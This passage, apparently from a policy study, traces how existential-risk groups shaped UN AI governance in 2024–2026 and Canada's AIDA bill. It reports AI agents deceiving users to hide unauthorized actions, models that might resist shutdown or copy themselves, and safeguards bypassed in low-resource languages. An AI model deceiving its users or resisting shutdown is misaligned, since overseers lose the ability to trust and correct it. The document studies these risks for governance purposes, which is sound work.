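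The Body accepted that openness is a matter of degree and suggested workshops on the limits, "if any", of open-source approaches to the most advanced AI, which is close to what GPI wanted. However, it worried mainly about companies that call a model open while hiding how they trained it, and did not discuss the point that publication is irreversible. It wrote that most open-source models are available through a programming interface, with the code kept private. That describes a closed model, which its owner can switch off. The Body had also held a deep dive on the subject in May, so the discussion probably came more from that session than from GPI.

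### Uncontrollable AI

The closest match is on thresholds, in the closing pages about a possible international AI agency. The Body declined to recommend one because nobody had yet made the case for it and governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. But it listed developments that might change that assessment, including the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" and signs of "superintelligence", which it said did not exist in current systems. States might then need a global mechanism to enforce red lines.

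The Body supported this by arguing, as GPI might have, that AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, so if states wait for a threat to appear, "any response will come too late". It also recalled that in 1975 biologists tied the containment required for gene-splicing experiments to the estimated risk, and in effect prohibited the most dangerous ones. This precedent comes close to GPI's weaker request for more caution about more severe outcomes.

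Yet the Body recommended continued monitoring. It suggested that a scientific panel commission research on the question and that governments share information about incidents. The proposed UN office for AI would treat "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" as an early topic for dialogue. GPI had wanted states to commit to a response before a threshold was crossed. Under the Body's plan, crossing one would only give states a reason to start negotiating a new treaty, which can take years.

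The passage in the final report contains something GPI's researchers wanted, but it probably did not come from them. The terms of reference already included the question of a new agency, and the interim report had a sentence on a rogue AI system escaping control, which Bryson tried to tone down in reply. During the same months, the Simon Institute was asking for red lines for advanced AI in the Compact. Tallinn or Zeng could also have raised the subject in the Body's meetings.

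The one visible sign of an existential-risk organization's influence is a footnote in the Body's summary. It accompanies a mention of extinction and links to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. GPI's submission does not cite this statement. It refers the Body to a paper by Yoshua Bengio and others and to a report commissioned by the US State Department, but the final report cites neither in the part where GPI wanted them.

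### The survey of 348 experts

In May 2024 the office of the UN technology envoy polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the Body. It asked how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. About 71% were concerned or very concerned overall.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
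| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| AI systems acting in unintended ways, including loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% |

The two harms at the bottom were the only ones among the 14 that worried fewer than half the experts. This result does not settle GPI's claim that existential risk is a mainstream concern. GPI's proposed paragraph was about "the coming decades", and an expert could believe that AI may well destroy humanity in 2045 without worrying about the end of 2025. The poll also did not cover extinction or measure how bad experts thought each harm would be, so two people could be equally "concerned" about disinformation and about loss of control while imagining consequences of quite different sizes.

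In this poll, experts from outside the UN's Western group rated unintended autonomous actions at 3.28 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 for those within it, one of the larger gaps in the survey. This is surprising because people often describe fear of losing control of AI as a preoccupation of rich Western countries. The experts came largely from the networks of the Body and the envoy's office, so the numbers may not hold for AI experts in general, but they give the Body no reason to treat loss of control as a Western subject.

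The Body said little about extreme risks when it described the disagreement over AI. It wrote that discussions about AI "often resolve into extremes", with some people expecting boundless benefits and others fearing unemployment, division "and even extinction". It did not know which future was more likely, so it concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact".

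That reasoning has a gap, because not knowing how likely a disaster was did not justify leaving it aside. GPI had proposed the precautionary principle for this situation. A more practical defence is that the Body had under a year and needed proposals that 193 governments might accept. Its members had agreed to publish a "majority consensus", which did not require anyone to endorse every point, but a strong statement on extinction might still have divided them. The disagreement continued after the report came out. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others rank them with pandemics and nuclear war.

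### The published summary of the responses

The Body condensed the feedback on its principles into a single page. The fifth principle, which covers human rights, had the strongest support from governments, companies, civil society and academics alike. The Body concluded that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance" and that this commitment applied to all its recommendations. Respondents also wanted clearer plans for putting the principles into practice, ways to hold companies responsible, and more on data. Some asked for a new institution with "muscle and teeth".

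The page's summary omits the unusual arguments, with no mention of extinction, precaution, future generations or moral standing. According to the page, academic institutions liked the principles' universality and wanted better engagement with stakeholders, which would be an odd description of GPI's submission. However, the page covers only the principles, and GPI made its main case about extinction under risks.

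Human-rights law would also guide the proposed scientific panel as a "compass for defining pertinent risks". An existential-risk organization seeking the panel's attention would therefore do well to argue from the right to life. GPI did not make that argument and invoked human rights only once, to warn that safety measures might violate the rights of AI systems.

### AI as a product

In a submission written with Barbora Bromová, a master's student, Bryson challenged the premise shared by GPI and the Body. Bryson and Bromová argued that AI is a collection of programming techniques and digital services, so it makes no sense to ask what "it" will do to humanity. The useful question, in their view, is what governments can and should do differently now that people have these tools.

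From this they concluded that AI is a product whose seller is liable for the harm it does unless the seller can prove that the customer misused it. In their view, a company that builds a service on someone else's model must compensate its customers, and can then try to recover the money from its supplier. Governments can require developers to document how they made and tested a system, as the EU's AI Act does, even if nobody can explain each of its outputs. Bryson thought that describing AI as mysterious and unknowable helped companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

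Bryson therefore asked the Body to support binding rules but not claims of an existential threat. Bryson wanted the sentence about a rogue system to say that AI might escape control "temporarily", as had arguably already happened in stock-market "flash crashes", which people had quickly resolved. Bryson also defended regulation that comes after the technology, arguing that governments normally deal with known harms.

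Product liability is the better approach for most of the harms in the survey. A woman rejected by a hiring program because of her sex needs someone to sue, and a debate about superintelligence will not help her. Product liability also provides an identifiable responsible party and a remedy that a court can order, which existential risk lacks in human-rights law, and it does not require agreement about the probability of extinction. The complaint about language is also fair, since "AI might escape" can distract from the company that decided to train the system and the managers who skipped a test.

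But liability does not work in the case GPI cared about, where the damage would far exceed the company's worth. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion than one that would cost $10 billion. Governments also sometimes regulate products before anyone is hurt, as when they license nuclear reactors and test new medicines. The AI Act, which Bryson praised, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

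GPI's scenarios need only one program that pursues a goal in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop, so the point that AI is not a single actor doesn't rule them out. Past flash crashes show that people can recover from losing control of a simple system they can switch off, but this is weak evidence about a system that can copy itself elsewhere.

GPI's researchers limited precaution to "cost-effective" measures, but nobody can calculate cost-effectiveness without some estimate of the risk. Their emphasis on moral standing may also have weakened the submission, because an official who was undecided about extinction could have dismissed all of it after reading about possible legal personhood for software.

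The two positions can be combined. A government could require safety tests before release because AI is a product, and make the tests stricter for models that might do irreversible damage. The Body came close to this in its list of possible triggers for stronger rules, which included both uncontrollable AI and systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state. An untraceable system would leave Bryson's injured customer with no one to sue.

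## The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which states created to carry out part of the Global Digital Compact, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its two co-chairs write a summary, which is not binding. Groups concerned with existential risk or future generations contributed a fact sheet, a consultation response and side events. The co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, which include human rights and the protection of children but not catastrophic risk. But human-rights coalitions moved closer to the positions of existential-risk organizations that summer by asking for a red line on AI that adds to the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

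### The consultation

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the dialogue. Outside organizations could speak at a consultation in March and answer a written questionnaire. At the consultation, Edwards (2026) congratulated the co-chairs on "a very inclusive process" (*Global Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). More than 1,500 written submissions had been made since January, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*.

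Respondents chose up to four priorities from the seven subjects in the Dialogue's founding resolution, then answered ten open questions in at most 300 words each. If everyone had written the maximum, the co-chairs would have received about 4.5 million words. Three of the questions were about how outsiders could contribute, whose views were missing, and which meeting formats would work best.

None of the questions was specifically about risks, although the UN advisory body's 2024 form had a separate box for them. Respondents worried about catastrophe could raise it under the question about issues that the seven subjects had missed. Another question was about how gaps in governance were affecting "your country, region, or sector", which doesn't fit well with a danger to everyone that has not happened yet.

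The UN grouped the seven subjects into four clusters for discussion in Geneva. One covered AI's opportunities and its effects on society, and another covered the gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access. A third combined safe, secure and trustworthy AI with interoperability, which means making different countries' rules work together. The fourth combined human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. For anyone worried about loss of control, this split one problem between two sessions, because delegates would discuss whether a system is safe separately from whether people can oversee it.

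### FLI's fact sheet

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives delegations a few pages of figures, sorted under the four clusters. FLI had sent the UN a long list of requests in 2023, but this time it made none and wrote only that it looked forward to governments' leadership.

On safety, FLI wrote that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could complete software tasks that would take a programmer almost 17 hours, with a 50% success rate, up from about 10 minutes two years earlier. FLI also cited at least 44 documented cases in which an agent had acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent used deception to hide what it had done, and in five the deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

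Under human rights, FLI said that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. It also said that AI-related incidents had led to 33 deaths between March and May 2026, and that 30% of the victims were minors. It added that four out of five American high-school and college students used AI for schoolwork, but only half of middle and high schools had a policy on it.

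FLI took this division from the UN's agenda, so it may not reflect FLI's own view of what human rights cover. But a human-rights official who read only the last part of the sheet would find deepfakes, chatbots and homework, and nothing about deceptive agents. The division also supports the idea that safety is about future machines while human rights are about people today. That is the view existential-risk organizations most need to change if they want rights advocates as allies.

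FLI missed an opportunity under the heading "Rights to life and health". The right to life is probably the best legal basis for an argument about catastrophic risk, but FLI used the heading for the 33 deaths and for air pollution from AI computing. It could have added experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, labelled as estimates. Nobody can give a source for the number of people an uncontrolled system will kill, but the fact sheet's pollution figure of 1,300 premature deaths a year in the United States is itself a projection.

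FLI could also reasonably have put the 44 cases under human rights, because the UN's full title for that cluster included "human oversight", which FLI's shortened version omitted. An agent that hides its actions from its user defeats oversight, so these cases would have given human-rights delegates a documented reason to care about loss of control.

### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, says it exists to bring future generations into decisions about technology. That mission overlaps with work on existential risk but is not the same. The central concern of CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* was the "ungoverned transfer of autonomy" from people to AI systems that are opaque, unaccountable and hard to reverse. The submission does not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control.

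CFG explained why a gradual loss of control might be dangerous, which UNESCO's drafters had not done. Once an organization lets a system make certain decisions, its staff build their routines around the system, and those routines limit which decisions the organization can take back later. For example, a hospital might still have the legal power to switch off a diagnostic system after its doctors have become too out of practice to work without it.

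CFG proposed measuring the "autonomy gap", the difference between the autonomy that the law permits a system and the autonomy it has in use. Governments would report their gaps every year. CFG also asked for a working note on which of today's decisions future generations could still reverse, and for a permanent rapporteur to represent those generations. Wales has had a commissioner with a similar role under a 2015 law. Appointing a representative partly answers the objection that people not yet born cannot claim a right.

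CFG based its argument about people alive now on freedom of thought, which it called the right most directly at stake. This choice suits a human-rights forum because the right already exists and belongs to identifiable people. The right is less useful against catastrophe, because an AI system could help someone start a pandemic without interfering with anyone's thoughts.

CFG's most practical proposal for catastrophic risk was to build checks into AI chips that would record large training runs in a form neutral inspectors could verify. Such a tool could be used by the kind of agency FLI had asked for in 2023, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. CFG also wanted the Dialogue to report to the UN's disarmament office, because it thought machines were gaining autonomy fastest in defence. But states had excluded military AI from the Dialogue. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance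 efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had pointed out that this exclusion leaves the treatment of dual-use technology unclear. AI chips are one such technology, since the same chip can train a civilian or a military model.

### Side events

The Simon Institute held a side event with an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quotes only the Tsinghua institute's head, Xue Lan, who called open scientific cooperation indispensable for dealing with global challenges. Holding the event with a Chinese partner may have mattered more than anything the speakers said, because no agreement on advanced AI would work without both China and the United States.

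Four organizations, including the International Federation of the Red Cross, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the ICT4Peace foundation, launched a report on extreme risks during the summit, according to ICT4Peace. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) lists the risks as offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation of information, and loss of human control. It describes major powers as adopting increasingly compatible approaches to them. Humanitarian organizations are useful messengers on this subject because they are hard to accuse of ignoring people who are suffering now.

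### The dispute over present and future harms

Twenty-five organizations, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Global Partners Digital, sent the consultation a joint response on 7 May (Global Digital Rights Coalition, 2026). They asked the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus" on AI safety at earlier summits. They pointed to harms that people in many poorer countries already suffer, such as exploitative data-labelling work and online violence against women. They wrote that addressing these harms means grounding governance in "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks".

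This is a reasonable argument about priorities. The Dialogue lasts two days a year. A woman whose colleagues have circulated a fake nude image of her can explain what happened and what would have helped, while nobody can testify about a catastrophe that has not occurred. The people who warn of one also tend to work near the companies that build advanced AI, while many people harmed by existing systems live in countries with little influence over those companies.

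In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat. She had objected to talk of such threats in her 2024 response to the UN's advisory body. She again wanted governments to treat AI as a product with a legally responsible maker, and added that a system "must express the intentions of its operators" so that the operators can answer for what it does.

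That last requirement is close to what existential-risk organizations want. They worry that nobody yet knows how to guarantee it, and FLI's sheet lists 44 cases in which agents did not follow their users' intentions. Bryson could reply that a company that cannot guarantee it should not sell the product. If regulators enforced that rule strictly, they would keep the most dangerous systems off the market, but companies could still have them in their own laboratories.

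Existential-risk organizations also dispute the word "hypothetical," arguing that early signs of the risk have already appeared. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 public statement, notes that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and that companies are giving them more autonomy anyway. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a London meeting in December 2025 saw little time to intervene, perhaps, once a system can deceive people effectively or prevent them from shutting it down. On this view, it would be too late to act once people had experienced loss of control.

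The early signs show that the kind of behaviour in question exists, so the concern as a whole can no longer fairly be called hypothetical, though the risk of extinction still can. They do not prove that a catastrophe will follow. An agent that conceals an unauthorized change to a user's files is far less dangerous than one that nobody can stop, and 44 cases are very few among the many millions of tasks that people give to agents.

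Rights groups, like existential-risk organizations, accept the case for acting early, though the two disagree about which harms should come first. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wanted moratoria on high-risk systems to prevent "irreversible harms", and recommended the precautionary principle for AI's environmental effects. Participants at a Geneva meeting the day after the Dialogue urged governments not to wait for scientific consensus, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

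The choice is sometimes unnecessary. Speakers at that meeting reported that users can bypass a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. They described this as a current harm to billions of people whom safety research overlooks. It is also a catastrophic risk, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen in English might explain it in a language that its developers hardly tested.

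### From the Global Call to the coalitions' red lines

The Future Society helped to launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people had signed it by then, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, and its website later listed more than 300, along with over 90 organizations. The call asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The Dialogue was always unlikely to produce such an agreement in time, since it adopts no agreements and next meets in May 2027.

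The statement was written for a broad coalition. It lists engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic human-rights violations in one sentence, warns that meaningful human control will become harder, and does not mention extinction.

Rights groups that demanded red lines in 2026 were not simply copying The Future Society, because the idea was older than the campaign and rights groups had already used it. In January 2023, they had asked for bans in the Council of Europe's treaty. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a March 2024 meeting in Beijing where scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for red lines against catastrophic risks.

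Three days before the Dialogue, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) defined red lines more narrowly, as prohibitions on systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. These prohibitions are for harms "inherent to a system's purpose", which no safeguard can prevent. Predictive policing might fit that description, but loss of control does not, because no company builds a model for that purpose.

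After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions listed what they wanted the co-chairs' summary to include. The list, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (31 July 2026), was meant to be illustrative. The table compares it with examples from the Global Call's campaign, taken from SpaceDaily and Blog Watch's *AI red lines*.

| Subject | The campaign's examples, 2025 | The five coalitions' list, July 2026 |
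|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Systems that help to develop them | Systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Lethal force | Killing without meaningful human control | Systems that enable lethal force |
| Surveillance | Mass surveillance | Biometric mass surveillance |
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned where it leads to harmful treatment |
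| Deception | AI that passes itself off as a person | Manipulative or deceptive design |
| Nuclear command | No delegation to AI | Not listed |
| Cyberattacks | No uncontrolled agents that could disrupt infrastructure | Not listed |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Only with explicit human authorization | Not listed |
| Shutdown | Immediate, if people lose control | Not listed |

The lists overlap on five of the nine subjects. The coalitions left out self-replication and shutdown, the two subjects that concern loss of control most directly. Even so, participants at the 8 July meeting, many of them from civil society, called for developers to have obligations on "controllability".

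The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats is the most significant overlap. Neither the Global Digital Rights Coalition's May response nor Global Partners Digital's early July examples include it, although both organizations belong to the group behind the July list. Surveillance and social scoring are uses of AI that a government or company chooses, whereas a general-purpose model may add to the threat from biological weapons simply because it contains a great deal of biological knowledge, whatever its developer intended. A government can enforce this red line only by testing what a model can do, preferably before release, and existential-risk organizations have been requesting that kind of test for years.

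It is unclear who proposed the entry. The Future Society's London meeting had covered the same threats, but so had the report launched at the side event in Geneva, and governments already had policies on them. On the four-step scale, the entry counts as an idea that several parties asked for. The coalitions also justified it differently from the campaign. They wanted human-rights law to determine which uses are unacceptable, and argued that the General Assembly had already accepted the principle in a 2024 resolution on AI. The Global Call relied on "universally unacceptable risks" and proposed building on companies' voluntary commitments as well as existing international rules.

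The human-rights basis has the advantage of already binding states, but it gives little help in deciding how much extra knowledge of biology is too much. The 76 experts at The Future Society's meeting had similar trouble with their own proposals, which included banning AI systems from continuously updating themselves and from controlling the hardware they run on. They noted that AI was already helping to improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. They also expected governments to claim national-security exemptions, as states had done in the Council of Europe's treaty.

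### The meeting in Geneva

According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 1,000 outside organizations. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue with four priorities. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists them as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. IISD, which reports on UN meetings about sustainable development, lists "red lines" instead of human rights. Guterres presumably spoke of the two together, as the rights coalitions did.

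"Safety" was also a broad term, and a delegate could strongly support safe AI without thinking about loss of control. Wang and Chen report that Guterres put safety first, especially for children, whom he wanted to protect from manipulation and abuse. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, illustrated AI's harms with sexual deepfakes, most of which target women and girls.

The UN's new scientific panel presented its preliminary report on the first day. Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known scientific voices on catastrophic risk from AI, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists both as speakers at the opening. The panel's members wrote the report in three months and, according to Xinhua, warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Global Network Initiative's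 *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that participants in Geneva also acknowledged this widening gap.

The panel's warning was more encouraging for existential-risk organizations than its mandate had suggested. States had removed the word "capabilities" from the panel's terms of reference, but the panel still compared safeguards with capabilities.

Three opening speeches at the next morning's session on safe AI, recorded in the UN's automatic transcript *Thematic discussion 3*, show what officials took from the report. Costa Rica's co-chair cited the panel's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no meaningful part in the main discussions of AI governance. The other co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, recalled Ressa's view of scientific evidence as an antidote to both fearmongering and techno-utopianism. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology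 envoy, concluded that regulators must keep watching a system after its release because agents' behaviour can change.

None of the three mentioned catastrophe or loss of control by name. They spent more time on interoperability, the cluster's other subject. The first panel discussion began with how to match one country's rules to another's. A speaker from Infosys explained that "transparency" means an explainable model in one standard and proper records in another. These problems are real, but they concern companies that want to follow several countries' rules at once.

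Finlay came closest to existential-risk organizations' position. She called for precautionary action, on the advice of independent experts, on "the most severe risks" and for the most vulnerable groups, such as children. Costa Rica wanted countries to have compatible systems for reporting AI incidents before the 2027 meeting. The Simon Institute had requested such systems in 2023, but the Compact had left them out. Costa Rica also wanted people to be able to revoke an AI agent's permissions effectively. That would help if an agent began to act dangerously, although Costa Rica's reason was accountability across borders.

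The researchers at the Global Priorities Institute had asked the UN to stop promoting open models. Wang and Chen report that one panel member, Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, instead recommended open-source AI as a way for poorer countries to adapt the technology to local needs.

Governments' statements had little common ground. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, whereas the European Union, Australia and Uruguay did. The article also found very little about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to AI. Rights advocates could not assume that most governments shared their focus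 on human rights, and existential-risk organizations were in an even weaker position.

### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks.
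- Deep gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so countries need to cooperate and make their approaches compatible.

The four areas do not include loss of control, catastrophic harm or red lines. The co-chairs were describing what they thought most participants could accept, so a missing point was not common ground, though participants may still have raised it. The table grades the main requests against the four areas.

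| Request | Who made it | In the four areas of convergence | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights throughout the life cycle | Global Digital Rights Coalition | Governments and others must "consider" them | Several parties asked |
| Common methods for checking whether rules work | CFG | A general call for compatible approaches | Several parties asked |
| Red lines | Global Digital Rights Coalition, Global Partners Digital, the five coalitions | Absent | No trace |
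| A precautionary approach | The five coalitions | Absent | No trace |
| Attention to what future generations can reverse | CFG | Absent | No trace |
| Checks built into AI chips | CFG | Absent | No trace |

FLI is missing from the table because its sheet contained no proposals for the co-chairs to accept or reject. The sheet's figures may have informed some delegates.

Rights groups did only slightly better. The Global Digital Rights Coalition had written that all human rights must be protected, respected and promoted throughout AI's life cycle. The co-chairs used almost the same terms but required only that people consider these rights. Much of this wording is also in the founding resolution, so the coalition cannot claim credit for it. Neither the rights groups' red lines nor the broader ones in the Global Call had enough support to count as a convergence.

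Children were the one group that the co-chairs singled out. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that child protection stood out among the recurring themes. It attracts support because the harm is visible, the victims are blameless, and no government wants to oppose it. Existential-risk organizations have no equivalent issue, although the experts at The Future Society's meeting had put children's safety and loss of control on the same list of red lines.

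The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation observed that by late September, leading researchers and technology executives outside the UN were already publicly disagreeing about whether to slow the development of AI.

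## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 Canada's government proposed a national law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. AIDA never became law. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) asked the parliamentary committee studying the bill for a moratorium on the most dangerous systems, backed by prison terms. Less than four weeks later, the minister proposed rules for general-purpose AI. The timing and the official explanation suggest that he was responding mainly to chatbots, and that European law shaped the limits of his proposals.

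### A trade law with a reference to human rights

Whether AIDA was a rights-based instrument is disputed. Its stated purposes were to set common rules for international and interprovincial trade in AI systems, and to prohibit conduct that could seriously harm individuals. It drew on human-rights law mainly in its definition of "biased output", which *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets out beside the later changes. Output was biased if it disadvantaged a person, without justification, on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex.

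The bill defined "harm" as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. It did not apply to federal government institutions, or to anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

The government considered the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) a law about rights. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the industry department that wrote the bill, described the right to equality and freedom from discrimination as AIDA's "cornerstone". Tim McSorley, who coordinates a coalition of civil liberties groups, complained in The Hill Times (2024) that the act failed to mention human rights. A joint statement published by OpenMedia, a digital rights group, called AIDA "fundamentally broken" and a risk to human rights "for the sake of narrow industry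 interests". The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sent 23 recommendations on parts of the bill, according to Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation*.

McSorley's complaint is too strong if taken literally, because AIDA's definition of biased output cited a human-rights statute. But equality was the only right AIDA dealt with in any detail. The act did not require companies to consider freedom of expression or the right to life.

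### AIGS Canada's first brief

Members of Parliament sent the bill to the House of Commons industry committee in April 2023. AI Governance & Safety Canada (2023) submitted its brief on 3 November and was open about its tactics. It would first set out what it thought Canadians needed, then help the committee to find compromises. It proposed four tiers of AI:

- **Unacceptable risk:** a moratorium, which a new regulator could lift for a particular system if its safety was proved beyond reasonable doubt.
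- **High risk, general-purpose:** licences, audits, incident reports, security standards and public consultation before release.
- **High risk, single-purpose:** the bill's existing requirements, for uses such as hiring or sentencing.
- **Moderate or low risk:** no duties under the act.

Merely possessing a system in the top tier would be a crime. The tier covered systems able to design weapons of mass destruction, copy themselves to outside servers, modify themselves unprompted, acquire resources on their own, actively deceive people or prevent anyone from shutting them down. It also covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, which AIGS Canada estimated to be slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

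The threshold was the proposal's weakest point. The European Union later chose the same figure for its AI Act, but only as a sign that a model might pose systemic risks and needed extra checks. AIGS Canada's version would make all the leading models of 2026 illegal in Canada until someone proved them safe. Proving this would be extremely hard, since AIGS Canada argued that nobody can reliably predict what larger models will be able to do. It defended a ban as the right default on the grounds that no reliable way of reducing these risks existed.

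AIGS Canada also wanted the act to cover research and development, because a model might learn during training to resist shutdown, and someone could steal it before release. It asked Parliament to remove the exemptions for government and national security, and to extend the act to open-source models and political parties. Under its proposal, a new commission with at least 50 staff, modelled on Canada's nuclear safety regulator, would enforce the rules.

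In its brief, AIGS Canada proposed adding a statement to the bill's preamble that AI might soon surpass human abilities in every field and bring unprecedented individual and collective risks, including a global catastrophe. To justify going beyond trade, it argued that the constitution allowed Parliament to act because advanced AI was a new problem that the provinces could not solve separately. This avoided having to identify a rights-holder for a risk to everyone, but it did not connect that risk with the equality rights already in the bill.

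### The minister's amendments

The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee his full amendments on 28 November 2023. The table compares them with the original bill and AIGS Canada's first brief, and rates how closely the amendments match the brief. The amendments were only proposals, so even a close match would not mean that the law had changed.

| Matter | Original bill, 2022 | Minister's amendments | AIGS Canada's request | Step on the scale |
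|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | No separate rules | Risk assessment, testing and an outside check before release | Licences, audits, incident reports and standards | An idea kept without its catastrophic rationale |
| High-impact systems | Left to regulations | Seven classes of use, including hiring and policing | Tiers based partly on a system's abilities | No trace |
| Research and development | Design and development covered | Duties apply only once a system is on the market or in use | Covered from the planning stage | No trace |
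| Models that are not yet complete systems | Not covered | Covered if meant for a high-impact system | All covered | An idea kept without its catastrophic rationale |
| Regulator | Main powers held by the minister | A commissioner with audit powers, still inside the department | A commission with independently appointed leaders | An idea that several parties asked for |
| Government and national security | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | No trace |
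| Moratorium on dangerous systems | Absent | Absent | Included, with prison terms | No trace |
| Global catastrophe | Absent | Absent | Named in the preamble | No trace |

AIGS Canada's brief cannot have prompted the rules on general-purpose AI. Champagne told the committee in September that he was considering amendments, and he included general-purpose systems in an overview on 3 October, a month before the brief. AIGS Canada may have had some influence earlier, since it took part in the department's round tables on a voluntary code for generative AI, though others took part too.

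The department's explanation focused on chatbots and image generators. It said general-purpose systems posed "societal-scale risks", especially when open to the public, and gave disinformation as its example. Developers would have to make their best efforts to ensure that people could identify AI-generated text, images and video, and a chatbot would have to identify itself if a user might mistake it for a person. The explanation did not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. Champagne had certainly heard arguments about those dangers, because he had just spent two days at Britain's summit on the most advanced AI (Government of Canada, *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use*, 2023).

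The department cited the EU's AI Act as the reason for three other changes. It limited the duties to systems on the market, made companies responsible for substantial changes to a system, and required written accountability frameworks. The first change hurt existential-risk organizations most because it removed the development stage, which the bill had originally covered.

The general-purpose rules could still have reduced catastrophic risk. Before release, a developer would have had to assess the harm from any "reasonably foreseeable" use, which could include help with making a weapon. An operator would have had to suspend a system if its safeguards against serious harm were not working. But neither duty would have applied to a dangerous model that a company kept in its own laboratory.

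The bill gained one explicit reference to human rights. When changing the list of high-impact uses, the cabinet would have had to consider the effects on rights in the international treaties Canada has joined. This duty applied to the government's choice of what to regulate, and companies would have had no similar duty.

### Bengio's testimony and the second brief

Yoshua Bengio, then co-chair of the government's advisory council on AI and later co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 February 2024 (*Evidence, Number 108*, 2024). He said that superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, or possibly within a few years, and that Canada was not ready. His opening statement did not mention extinction.

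Bengio supported AIDA and asked for three changes. First, the law should take some effect immediately, because under the existing plan enforcement was about two years away. He suggested a registry in which developers of systems above a certain capability level would report their safety measures to the government. Second, the list of high-impact systems should include threats to national security and society, such as systems that could help design weapons or that found ways to copy themselves against instructions. Third, developers should have to demonstrate safety before they finished training a system.

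The second request addressed a flaw in the minister's list, which sorted systems by intended use and so left out loss of control. AI Governance & Safety Canada's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024), dated 1 March, put the same point first among five remaining requests. The organization argued that the schedule of high-impact systems should list dangerous capabilities as well as uses.

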